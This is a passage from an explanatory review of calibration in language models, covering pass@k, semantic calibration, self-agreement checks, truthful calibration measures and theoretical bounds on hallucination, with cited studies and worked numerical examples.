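This measure rewards a model for varying its answers. The always-A model is right on 60% of questions however many attempts it gets. The model that matches p gets 46% with one attempt, 68% with two and 85% with four. To get the last figure, we calculate pass@4 separately for the questions where A, B and C are true, which gives 0.97, 0.76 and 0.34, and then average over all questions. Putting the overall accuracy of 0.46 into the formula would overstate the result at 91%, because extra attempts help less on questions with low success rates.

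Yang and colleagues tested how well different kinds of information predict pass@k on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. One prediction used each question's success rate, measured from many replies. Another used the correctness of one reply, which is the perfect target under response calibration. The third came from a probe, a simple linear model trained to predict the success rate from the language model's internal activity as it reads the question. The mean squared errors for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, were:

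| Quantity predicted | From the measured success rate | From the correctness of one reply | From the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.0000 | 0.0542 | 0.0471 |
| pass@4 | 0.0000 | 0.0884 | 0.0417 |
| pass@16 | 0.0000 | 0.1251 | 0.0265 |
| pass@64 | 0.0005 | 0.1536 | 0.0134 |

A single reply becomes a worse guide to whether a model will succeed within k attempts as k grows, because it can only give a prediction of 0 or 1. If the model's success rate on a question is 0.3, a single reply will be wrong seven times in ten. Each wrong reply gives a prediction of failure however often the model tries, but the model will almost certainly succeed within 64 attempts.

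Pass@k is a function of the success rate, so predicting it from the measured success rate gives near-zero error almost by definition. The near-zero errors show how much one reply leaves out, but they don't show that anyone can predict pass@k with little compute. The probe's results are better evidence on that question, and they are mixed. On AIME problems at k = 64, the error for Qwen3-8B was 0.2992 with the probe, 0.4170 with the single reply, and 0.0036 with the measured success rate.

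Pass@k is most useful where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. Someone who asks a system four times where a painter was born may well get the right town in one of the replies, but still has to find out which reply is right. The formula also applies to bad outcomes, so a tester can use it to estimate how likely a rare failure is to appear over many uses.

### What sampling costs

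The number of replies needed depends on what is being measured. Two replies per question are enough to compare two models' average Brier scores over a large test, twice as many as single-answer marking uses. For a fixed total number of replies, it is usually better to add questions than to draw more replies to the same ones. Estimating the success rate on one particular question takes many more replies, and a 95% margin of 5 percentage points can require nearly 400. Yang and colleagues found that 100 replies gave stable results for their comparisons, and often fewer did.

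Probes use far less compute, less than it takes to produce one token, but they may not transfer to new subjects. Yang and colleagues trained a probe for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on school maths problems and applied it to difficult factual questions. The probe's capability loss on those questions was 0.60, about twice the loss from choosing confidence levels at random.

Small samples also exaggerate how consistent a model is. Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability and a tester draws ten replies. Whichever answer appears more often will make up 62% of the replies on average, although its true probability is 50%. Wang and colleagues call this a winner's curse and avoid it by using one set of replies to choose the most common answer and a separate set to measure its frequency. This method tends to understate the top answer's probability instead, because the first set sometimes picks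 a less probable answer. Wang and colleagues prove that it still gives a lower calibration error on close questions, but that error is nearer to the value unlimited sampling would give only on the very closest ones.

Errors in grouping are harder to remove by drawing more replies. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) shows some groups of words that its method formed automatically, including one with "plane", "airplane" and "aircraft" and another with "cold", "chilly" and "chilling". Those groups might be adequate for a casual question, but a helicopter is an aircraft and not a plane. Wang and colleagues use a language model to decide which replies give the same answer. This avoids hand-written rules but makes the result depend on that model's judgement.

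The two-sample score is especially sensitive to inconsistent grouping. Suppose the always-A model words its answer in two ways, equally often. The program that marks replies accepts both wordings when A is true, but the program that compares replies treats them as different answers. Only half of the pairs then count as agreeing, and the model's average score rises from 0.20 to 0.70, well above the 0.46 of the model that matches p. Two replies that are both marked right but counted as different score 2, which should be impossible, so testers can look for such pairs. It is safer to group the replies and the reference answer together, then use those groups to determine both which replies are right and which agree.

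The marking can also be wrong. *Semantic Token Clustering* uses GPT-4.1 to judge accuracy, because lists of reference answers often leave out valid ones and measures of textual similarity need arbitrary cut-offs. But a judge that makes occasional mistakes can badly distort pass@k. If it wrongly accepts 2% of false replies at random, a model that never answers correctly will seem to succeed within 64 attempts on 73% of questions. Drawing more replies would make this worse, so a tester who reports pass@64 should check the replies marked correct, especially on questions with only one or two.

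## When does a model's spread of answers match how often it is right?

After sampling replies to a question and grouping them by meaning, a tester next checks whether the frequencies of the answers are calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) call this property semantic calibration because it concerns the meanings of replies rather than their wording.

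Confidence calibration, the weaker version, concerns only the modal answer. Of the questions on which a model gives its modal answer with probability 0.6, that answer should be right on 60%. Full calibration, the stronger version, concerns every answer. Of the questions on which a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, those answers should be right on 60%, 30% and 10% respectively. In the running example, the model whose q matches p meets both standards. A model that answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 is confidence-calibrated, since A is right 60% of the time, but it isn't fully calibrated, since it gives C with probability 0.3 and C is right only 10% of the time.

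Testers usually show confidence calibration on a reliability diagram. They ask the model each question many times, say 50, and take the share of the most common answer as its confidence. If 35 of the 50 replies name the same town, the confidence is 0.70. They mark the most common answer to each question right or wrong, sort the questions into bands by confidence, and plot the share of correct answers in each band against the band's average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the points' average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of questions in each band. The model that always answers A has a single point, at confidence 1 and accuracy 0.6, and an ECE of 0.4.

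### Early evidence

The early evidence came from multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter and researchers can read its probability directly. According to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 documented that calibration error rose after instruction tuning. Instruction tuning trains a base model, which has only learned to predict text, to follow requests. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the same report as evidence that calibration can get worse even when accuracy improves.

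A year later, OpenAI researchers tested repeated sampling on questions without answer options. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with one undisputed answer each. The researchers asked each of four OpenAI models every question 100 times at temperature 1, grouped identical strings, and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. Accuracy rose with frequency in every model. The two were roughly equal for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The larger models were better calibrated than their smaller versions.

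SimpleQA's question writers kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI's earlier models was wrong. This removed many questions that those models reliably got right, so they and closely related models would look more overconfident on SimpleQA than on ordinary questions. Matching strings exactly makes models look less overconfident, because it counts different wordings of the same answer as separate answers, which lowers the measured confidence.

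### Base models that answer directly

Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple ran more than 650 tests on base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level maths), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA. Each prompt included five worked examples in the desired answer style. The style was a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for maths only, a chain of thought, meaning written reasoning followed by an answer. The two kinds of model and three styles gave six configurations.

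The researchers drew 50 replies to each question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They then applied a grouping function, which takes a question and a reply and returns the reply's group. For short answers and chains of thought in maths, the function extracted the final answer with simple text rules and standardised its notation. For full sentences, a second language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, extracted a short answer. On the factual questions, this model also judged whether two answers meant the same, so that "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" would count as one.

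| Style of reply | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Word or phrase | Calibrated | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Full sentence | Calibrated | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Chain of thought (maths) | Underconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Nearly all the base models, including those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. For these direct answers, model size made no noticeable difference to calibration, and calibration error didn't fall as accuracy rose. A small model can be wrong about most of SimpleQA and still be calibrated, provided its answers are scattered when it is wrong.

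The kind of further training seemed to affect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version tuned to imitate example replies, and a version of that tuned model trained further on preferences between pairs of replies. Only the last was badly miscalibrated. The first two had been trained on the log score, which is strictly proper, while the preference method does not use a proper score. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it is cleaner than most because all three versions started from the same base.

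The underconfidence of base models with chains of thought does little harm to someone who takes a majority vote. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, though it had only a modest share of the replies. Suppose a model gives the right answer to every problem 60% of the time and scatters its other replies among different wrong answers. Its most common answer is always right, so its confidence of 0.6 in that answer is far too low. Someone who reads only one reply will still get a wrong answer 40% of the time.

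### Why predicting text could produce calibration

Nobody trained these base models to be calibrated about meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues explain the result by arguing that when a model is miscalibrated, an easy change would lower its training loss. That loss is the negative log score, so lower is better.

Suppose there is a class of questions on which the model gives its modal answer with probability 0.7, but the answer is right only 60% of the time. We could multiply the probability of every string that expresses the modal answer by 6/7 and the probability of every other string by 4/3, which brings the confidence down to 0.6. On the 60% of questions where the modal answer is right, the true text becomes less probable and the loss rises by ln(7/6), or 0.154. On the other 40%, the true text becomes more probable and the loss falls by ln(4/3), or 0.288. On average,

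0.4 × 0.288 − 0.6 × 0.154 = 0.023,

so the loss falls by 0.023 per question. The adjustment requires no new facts about the world. If training had already found every easy improvement of this kind, the model would be calibrated.

The argument has three steps, and Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove only the first. They show that, for any way of grouping replies, a model is perfectly confidence-calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type would reduce its loss. They also prove a version for nearly calibrated models.

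The second step is to assume that base models have already made every improvement that is easy for them to learn. An earlier theorem by Błasiok and colleagues supports this in part. Roughly, if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then those adjustments cannot improve a somewhat larger network that has been trained to the lowest possible loss. But real training may not reach that loss.

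The third step is to identify which adjustments are easy. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely, it must start shifting probabilities at the first token, before the phrasing is determined. That requires estimating how likely it is to end up answering "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could make the adjustment if it had such an estimate at every point in the reply. Their proof shows that a model could represent the adjustment, but not that training would find it.

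This explanation fits the results. A model can often estimate the spread of its direct answers from the question alone, but with a hard maths problem it can't predict its answers until it has done the reasoning. Training on rewards or preferences does not minimise the log score, so the argument gives no reason to expect calibration afterwards. Rewarding right answers even pushes the model towards certainty, as we saw with the linear score.

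Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the explanation more directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from a GSM8K question alone. This test doesn't require knowing which answers are right. Where the add-on predicted the distribution well, the model tended to be calibrated. The worst predictions and the largest calibration errors occurred when models used chains of thought and when the smallest model answered in sentences. The comparison has only 15 points, all from one set of problems, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

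The explanation applies only to questions that resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. It also covers only confidence calibration. Full calibration would require the model to have made a much larger family of adjustments, too large to learn from a realistic amount of data.

### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

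Most people use instruction-tuned models, many of which now reason before answering. The theory does not cover these configurations, and the newer evidence on them is mixed.

Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on seven sets of mostly scientific questions. They confirmed that instruction tuning makes the probabilities of single answer letters less reliable, because many tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, whether or not it was right. Reasoning models varied by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral also concentrated their probability on one letter, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept it spread out. Agreement among ten sampled answers tracked accuracy much better across both instruction-tuned and reasoning models, even when the replies were long chains of reasoning.

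That seems to contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, who found chains of thought miscalibrated. (Müller and colleagues incorrectly describe the earlier work as limited to short answers.) Part of the conflict may arise because Müller and colleagues mainly summarize calibration by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across the bands of a reliability diagram. A model that is right 30%, 50% and 70% of the time when its confidence is 50%, 70% and 90% has a perfect correlation, yet it is overconfident by 20 points throughout. Müller and colleagues also tested multiple-choice questions by having the model judge each option separately, which is a different task from producing an answer.

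Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found severe overconfidence on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option science questions. Members of a university course sampled OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times per question. On 77% of the question runs, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its replies, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. Ding then drew ten samples per question from three newer Claude models on 48 of the questions. Opus 4.7, the most consistent, gave its most common answer in 94% of replies on average, but that answer was right on only 58% of the questions. Sonnet 4.6 varied more and was right on 63%.

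Some of this consistency is in which option letter the model picks rather than in its scientific answer. When Ding shuffled the options, the majority accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini fell from 50% to 29%, though this estimate is rough because it comes from only 48 questions. A few of the official answers also seem to be wrong. Still, these problems are unlikely to account for the 48% error rate among answers the model gives at least four times in five.

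*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence on the effect of reasoning itself. Althoubi tested Qwen3 models with written reasoning switched on and off, keeping the weights and everything else the same. For each question, Althoubi drew eight replies and estimated the chance that two wrong replies would give the same answer. Reasoning raised that chance in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five sets of questions. With the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the replies were right, from 37% to 14% on average. A user of a reasoning model will therefore see fewer wrong answers, but asking again is less likely to expose them. Althoubi sampled at temperature 0.6 and looked only at wrong replies, so the study doesn't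 measure calibration, but it suggests how highly consistent errors can arise.

Agreement among a tuned model's own samples can be a better way to judge its answers than the base model's probabilities, even if instruction tuning damages calibration. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared the two with five Qwen3 models, and agreement worked better on every set of questions. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead changes the training, rewarding replies according to both their correctness and their agreement with other replies, to make the answer distribution itself better calibrated.

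It seems reasonable to treat agreement among a tuned model's answers as evidence that an answer is right, but not to read 80% agreement as an 80% chance that it is right. Ding found a positive link between agreement and correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test. The link was weakest on GPQA for GPT-4.1, the model whose replies agreed most.

### A check that needs no probabilities

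If a model is fully calibrated, two independent replies to a question should agree as often as one reply is right, which a tester can check by sampling two replies per question. Two replies agree with probability Σq², and one reply is right with probability Σp(y)q(y). When q equals p, both are Σp². In the running example, both rates are 0.46.

This happens because, across questions that look alike to a calibrated model, the truth behaves like another draw from the model's distribution of answers, so comparing a reply with the truth is statistically the same as comparing it with a second reply. The model that always answers A agrees with itself 100% of the time but is right only 60% of the time.

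In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found the same equality in image classifiers. They trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting points, the order of the training images, or the images themselves, and counted how often each pair disagreed on new images. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, networks that differed only in their training images had an error rate of 34.1% and disagreed on 35.4% of images. Networks that differed only in their starting points had an error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7%. Disagreement was close to the error rate in both cases, and measuring it requires no correct labels.

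They proved that the two rates are equal on average if the whole collection of possible networks is calibrated, and noted that the proof also covers two random draws from a single calibrated model. The proof needs slightly less than full calibration. Of all the replies that a model gave with probability 0.3, a second draw will match 30%, by the definition of probability. If 30% of all the answers to which the model assigns probability 0.3 are right, then 30% of these replies are right too. The same is true at every other probability, so the overall rates are equal.

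Kirsch and Gal (2022) point out in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that calibration of the modal answer alone does not ensure that a model agrees with itself as often as it is right. For example, a model that answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, when these are correct with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, is confidence-calibrated. But two of its sampled answers match 46% of the time, while a single sampled answer is right only 42% of the time. A base model could therefore have a perfect reliability diagram for its modal answers and still fail the agreement check.

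Kirsch and Gal also object that using disagreement to estimate accuracy without labels is circular, because the estimate is trustworthy only if the model is calibrated on the questions at hand, and checking calibration requires labels. They found that collections of networks were less well calibrated where their members disagreed more, which is where a warning would be most useful. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem. A high rate of agreement among a language model's answers is therefore evidence of high accuracy only if someone has established that the model is calibrated on similar questions.

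With labels, comparing how often two replies agree with how often a single reply is right gives a simple test of calibration. On a thousand questions like those in the running example, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 0.02 for the model that matches p, so a gap of 0.1 would be clear evidence of miscalibration. We can also apply the test to GPT-4.1 using Ding's averages. Its modal answer made up 89% of replies on average, so two replies to the same question agreed at least 79% of the time. The modal answer was right in 48% of cases and other answers made up 11% of replies, so a single reply was right at most 59% of the time. The gap is therefore at least 20 points, which rules out full calibration on those questions.

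Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a third of the questions are like the running example, and a model always answers A to them. On the rest, it gives the right answer 60% of the time and each of four wrong answers 10% of the time, although it could have learned to be certain. Two of its answers to the same question match 100% of the time in the first group and 40% in the second, an average of 60%, which equals its accuracy. Running the test separately on easy and hard questions, or on maths and trivia, would make this less likely.

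The two replies must also come from the same model. When Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, both were wrong on 14 of the GPQA questions and gave the same wrong answer on 10 of them. This is about twice as often as would be expected from their individual habits, so agreement between models from different companies can also overstate accuracy.

### Calibration without information

A model that picks evenly among the three towns passes the agreement check, since two of its answers match one time in three and it is right one time in three. It is also calibrated, because it gives each town a probability of 1/3 and a third of the towns it considers are right. But it ignores all the evidence about A, B and C. Weather forecasters can likewise be calibrated while ignoring the evidence about a particular day if they announce the long-run frequency of rain every day.

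This model lacks sharpness, which means concentrating probability on few answers. A good forecaster needs both sharpness and calibration, and either is easy to get without the other. For example, the model that always answers A is sharp but not calibrated.

The Brier score combines them. Its expected value is twice the accuracy minus the rate of agreement. For a fully calibrated model those two rates are equal, so the score equals the rate of agreement. The model that picks evenly scores 0.33, the model that matches p scores 0.46, and a calibrated model with enough information to be certain every time would score 1. Among calibrated models, the sharpest therefore gets the highest Brier score. The always-A model is sharper than the first two but scores only 0.20 because it is miscalibrated.

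Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that a forecaster can lower calibration errors such as the ECE by hiding information. In their example, a long series of yes-or-no events has true probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who says 0.5 every time has an ECE close to zero, because about half the events happen. A forecaster who announces the true probability each time makes a different forecast for every event, so each forecast is compared with a single outcome, 0 or 1, and the measured error is at least 1/3.

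Wider bands reduce the problem but don't remove it. Hartline and colleagues prove that, for all the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the measured error. A developer who chose between two versions of a model by ECE alone might therefore pick the one that gives the same confidence on every question. Müller and colleagues also warn that when a model's confidences all fall in a narrow range near its average accuracy, the ECE can be low even though the confidences are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

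Hartline and colleagues call a measure truthful if forecasters get the lowest expected error by reporting the true probabilities. The squared error used in the Brier score is truthful, but it isn't a measure of calibration. Someone who correctly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated and still has a squared error of 0.25 on every toss.

Their own measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error, is both. It works as follows:

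1. Pick a random boundary between 0 and 1 and divide the forecasts into those below it and the rest.
2. In each group, add up the differences between forecasts and outcomes, and square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by the square of the number of forecasts.
4. Average the result over all possible boundaries.

For example, suppose the forecasts are 0.4 and 0.8, and only the second event happens. Forecast minus outcome is then 0.4 for the first and −0.2 for the second. The boundary has a 40% chance of falling between the two forecasts, which puts them in separate groups and gives 0.4² + (−0.2)² = 0.20. Otherwise both are in one group, which gives (0.4 − 0.2)² = 0.04. The average is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.104, and dividing by 2² gives 0.026.

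The measure is truthful because it doesn't divide each group's squared total by the size of the group, as the usual squared version of the ECE does. Random outcomes add noise to each squared total, and dividing by group size makes every occupied group add about the same amount, so a forecaster can reduce the total noise by using fewer groups. Without that division, the noise adds up to the same amount however the forecasts are grouped. The forecaster can then affect only the distance from the true probabilities, which is zero for an honest forecast.

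A tester could apply this measure to a language model by treating the share of samples that give the most common answer as the forecast, and whether that answer is correct as the outcome. This would remove the reward for hiding information but would not detect a lack of it. Any sound calibration measure must approach zero for every calibrated model as the test grows, so on a large test the model that picks a town at random and the model that matches p would get nearly the same score. The Brier score would still distinguish them, at 0.33 and 0.46.

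## Must a calibrated generator sometimes say false things?

In the running example, the model whose answers match the evidence is wrong on 54% of questions, because it has to name a town and doesn't have the information to name the right one. Even when "I don't know" is an allowed answer, a model trained only to predict text won't give it every time it lacks the information, because it learns to state facts as often as people do, and the people who wrote the facts down usually knew them.

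Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this idea into a theorem. Their main example is a post about what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, where and why. Facts like this are arbitrary, meaning that nobody who missed the post could work them out from other facts. A predictive phone keyboard should offer both "sandwich" and "salad" after "tuna". But if the same probabilities are used to generate whole posts, most of the posts will describe lunches that never happened.

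The theorem assumes conditions that favour the model. The training documents come independently from one unchanging source, each contains at most one arbitrary fact, and every fact is true. The model then writes documents without a prompt. It is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability, say one in a million, have that same frequency in the source on average.

Suppose 20% of the facts in new documents from the source don't appear in the training text. Statisticians call this share the missing mass. A calibrated model must give about 20% of its probability to statements that aren't in the training text. It has no way to separate the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false. For example, a person eats one lunch on a given day, out of many they could have eaten. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to false statements.

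Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but Alan Turing devised a simple way to estimate it, which Good published in 1953. If we set aside one training document at random, its fact would be new to someone who had read all the others only if it appears exactly once in the training text. So the share of documents whose fact appears exactly once, known as the Good–Turing estimate, is close to the missing mass when there are many documents. Kalai and Vempala conclude that the hallucination rate is at least this share minus the model's miscalibration and two usually small corrections. If half of all lunch posts reported a fact that appeared nowhere else, a calibrated model would be wrong about roughly half the lunches it described.

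### From judging statements to generating them

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to models that receive prompts and can abstain. The proof connects generating text to the easier task of judging whether a given text is valid. Valid texts include true statements and abstentions.

The judging test is half valid texts, drawn from the source, and half errors, drawn evenly from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test. If there are E possible errors, we count a text as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and as rejected otherwise. With V as the number of valid texts, the theorem is

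error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − V/E − δ.

The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the source give to the accepted texts.

The proof deals separately with the two ways of misjudging a text:

- **Accepting an error.** Each error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates an accepted error with a probability above 1/E. These errors therefore add at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misjudgement rate.
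- **Rejecting a valid text.** Suppose rejected texts make up a share m of the source. They make up m/2 of the test, because half of it comes from the source. The model must give rejected texts a total probability of at least m − δ. The valid ones can account for no more than V/E of this, since there are at most V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest goes to errors.

We can check the formula on one person whose birthday never appears in the training text, although the source always states it when the person comes up. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". A model that guesses evenly among the 365 dates gives each a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. It misjudges all the valid examples, which make up half the test, and δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364,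 or 99.5%, and the actual rate is 99.7%.

A model that always outputs "I don't know" never errs. It gives probability 1 to a reply that the source never uses for this person, so δ is 1 and the lower bound falls below zero. But a model that always gives the same wrong date also has a δ of 1, and it always errs. Miscalibration therefore makes it possible to avoid errors but doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid them.

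Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, an easy adjustment would reduce the training loss. Nakkiran and colleagues explained calibrated answer frequencies in the same way. The adjustment here multiplies the probabilities of all the accepted texts by a common factor, then rescales all probabilities to add up to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that the loss changes at a rate of exactly δ as this factor moves away from 1.

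The theorem also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. Older trigram models predicted each word from the previous two, so they could not use "She" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of". If that prompt and the same prompt beginning with "He" are equally common, any trigram model is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

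### If 20% of birthday facts appear once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues state the bound in terms of the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of them.

The 20% is a share of statements, not people. Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, covering 20 million people once each and one million celebrities 80 times each. Then 95% of the people are singletons, but the singleton rate is 20% because they account for only 20 million of the 100 million statements.

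The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples. With N at 100 million and δ at zero, the error rate is at least 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% = 18%. With only a million examples the guarantee would fall to about 8%, because the third term grows to 12%. The statement that the model errs on at least 20% is therefore an approximation for very large training sets.

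The errors need not concern the 20 million people mentioned once. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model that memorises every birthday it has seen even once and gives every date equal probability for everyone else. All its errors concern people who never appeared in training. The singletons matter only for estimating how often such people come up. This model's error rate is at most about 20.1% in our example, so the lower bound can't be raised much.

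No training method can do better on the unseen people without giving up calibration. The supplement's proof relies on the trained model not depending on birthdays it never saw, so we can treat those dates as if they were chosen after training. Whatever probabilities the model assigns, using them to tell valid dates from invalid ones is then no better than tossing a coin.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose that, for people the model hasn't seen in training, the source gives the date 70% of the time and abstains 30% of the time. A calibrated model does the same, and almost all the dates it gives are wrong. To avoid this, the model would have to abstain whenever it lacks the information, rather than as often as the writers did.

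The 20% figure also applies only if users ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Users who asked mainly about obscure people would get more errors.

### What escapes the bound

The bound gives no reason to expect errors on facts that are repeated often or that follow from rules. Most capital cities appear many times in any large collection of text, so their singleton rate is about zero, and models in fact rarely get them wrong. A model can also learn the rule behind a fact such as 572 being less than 120,523.

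Invented references to books and articles were among the most notorious early hallucinations, even though references should also be fairly safe because authors and publishers list them in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be to blame, which would mean that the singleton rate explains only some hallucinations.

Most of the theorem's idealised assumptions make it more convincing, because relaxing them to allow false statements in the training text or unfamiliar prompts would normally lead to more errors. The exception is the assumption that the training text gives no clue as to which unseen statements are true. This assumption fails for someone who eats the same lunch every day, and a model could learn such habits and make fewer errors. Kalai and Vempala prove a weaker bound for cases where some unseen statements are likelier than others. They also accept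 that real documents, which usually contain several related facts, might allow lower hallucination rates than their theory does.

A model can also avoid saying false things by being miscalibrated in the right way. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but its miscalibration, δ, is large. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

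Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked what kind of miscalibration is needed to avoid hallucination. Under the same assumptions about facts, they proved that the only sure way is never to produce a statement that is absent from the training text. They call the probability of producing such a statement the innovation rate. If a model spreads this probability widely, most of it goes to falsehoods because they far outnumber truths, and if the model concentrates it on a few statements, it has no basis for choosing true ones. On average, nearly all of a model's innovation is hallucination, whether or not the model is calibrated and however much text it was trained on.

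The theorem is less bleak than it sounds, because "innovation" here means asserting new arbitrary facts without new evidence. It does not cover a model that looks up a birthday on the web, since the search provides new evidence, or one that works out a sum, since the answer is not an arbitrary fact. Das and Srivastava also suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination without ending innovation.

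### Testing the relationship

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They started with bigram models, which predict each word or entry from the one before, and trained them on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts appearing exactly once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The 50% rate is consistent with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

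Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated their models by giving extra weight to some training examples. In some cases, counting about 6% of the examples one extra time halved the bigram models' hallucination rate.

They also fine-tuned four small neural language models on made-up biographies. They trained T5-Small on data with a singleton rate of about 28%, and repeated 5% of the examples ten times each in the last third of training. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on prompts for a particular fact stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it.

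The timing had the opposite effect in the two GPT-2 models. Repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, and repeating them early reduced it by 8–10%. Most current chatbots have the same basic design as GPT-2, which reads and writes in a single sequence, so this smaller reduction is probably more relevant to them. All four models are tiny by current standards, and their facts were much tidier than those in real text.

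The reduction may come with a loss of variety that the hallucination rate doesn't reflect. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in biographies that the model wrote unprompted, so a model could improve its score by repeatedly writing about a few familiar people. They warn that repeated examples may come to dominate what a model writes.

### Breadth and hallucination

A separate line of theory studies this tradeoff directly. In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan described a game in which an algorithm sees more and more valid strings from an unknown language and must produce new ones. The "language" can stand for all the true statements about some subject. The algorithm knows only that the language belongs to a certain collection, which may be infinite. They proved that if the languages in the collection can be numbered one, two, three and so on, some algorithm eventually produces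 only valid strings. But their algorithm does so by producing a narrower and narrower range of strings.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, say that an algorithm has breadth if, with enough data, it can produce every valid string it hasn't seen. They proved that, for most lists of languages, no algorithm in a large class that includes next-token predictors can have breadth and also avoid invalid strings. An algorithm can do both if it also sees examples labelled as invalid. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as a sign that feedback about what not to say, given after pretraining, may be crucial.

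Later work found that the sacrifice can be smaller. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) gave an algorithm that covers a positive share of the language, rather than all of it, and eventually stops making mistakes. Kleinberg and Wei later raised the guaranteed share to one half, according to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026). No algorithm can guarantee more, because the examples may use up the other half. But Kalavasis (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, reports that partial breadth can become as hard to achieve as stronger kinds if the algorithm must eventually stop changing, as a finished model does.

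Panigrahi and colleagues also allowed algorithms to keep making errors forever at a limited rate. For some uncountable lists, every algorithm must make errors at or above a particular rate. Allowing more hallucination also doesn't always increase breadth. For one list, an algorithm that avoids lasting errors can cover only a negligible share of the language, and allowing more errors doesn't increase that share.

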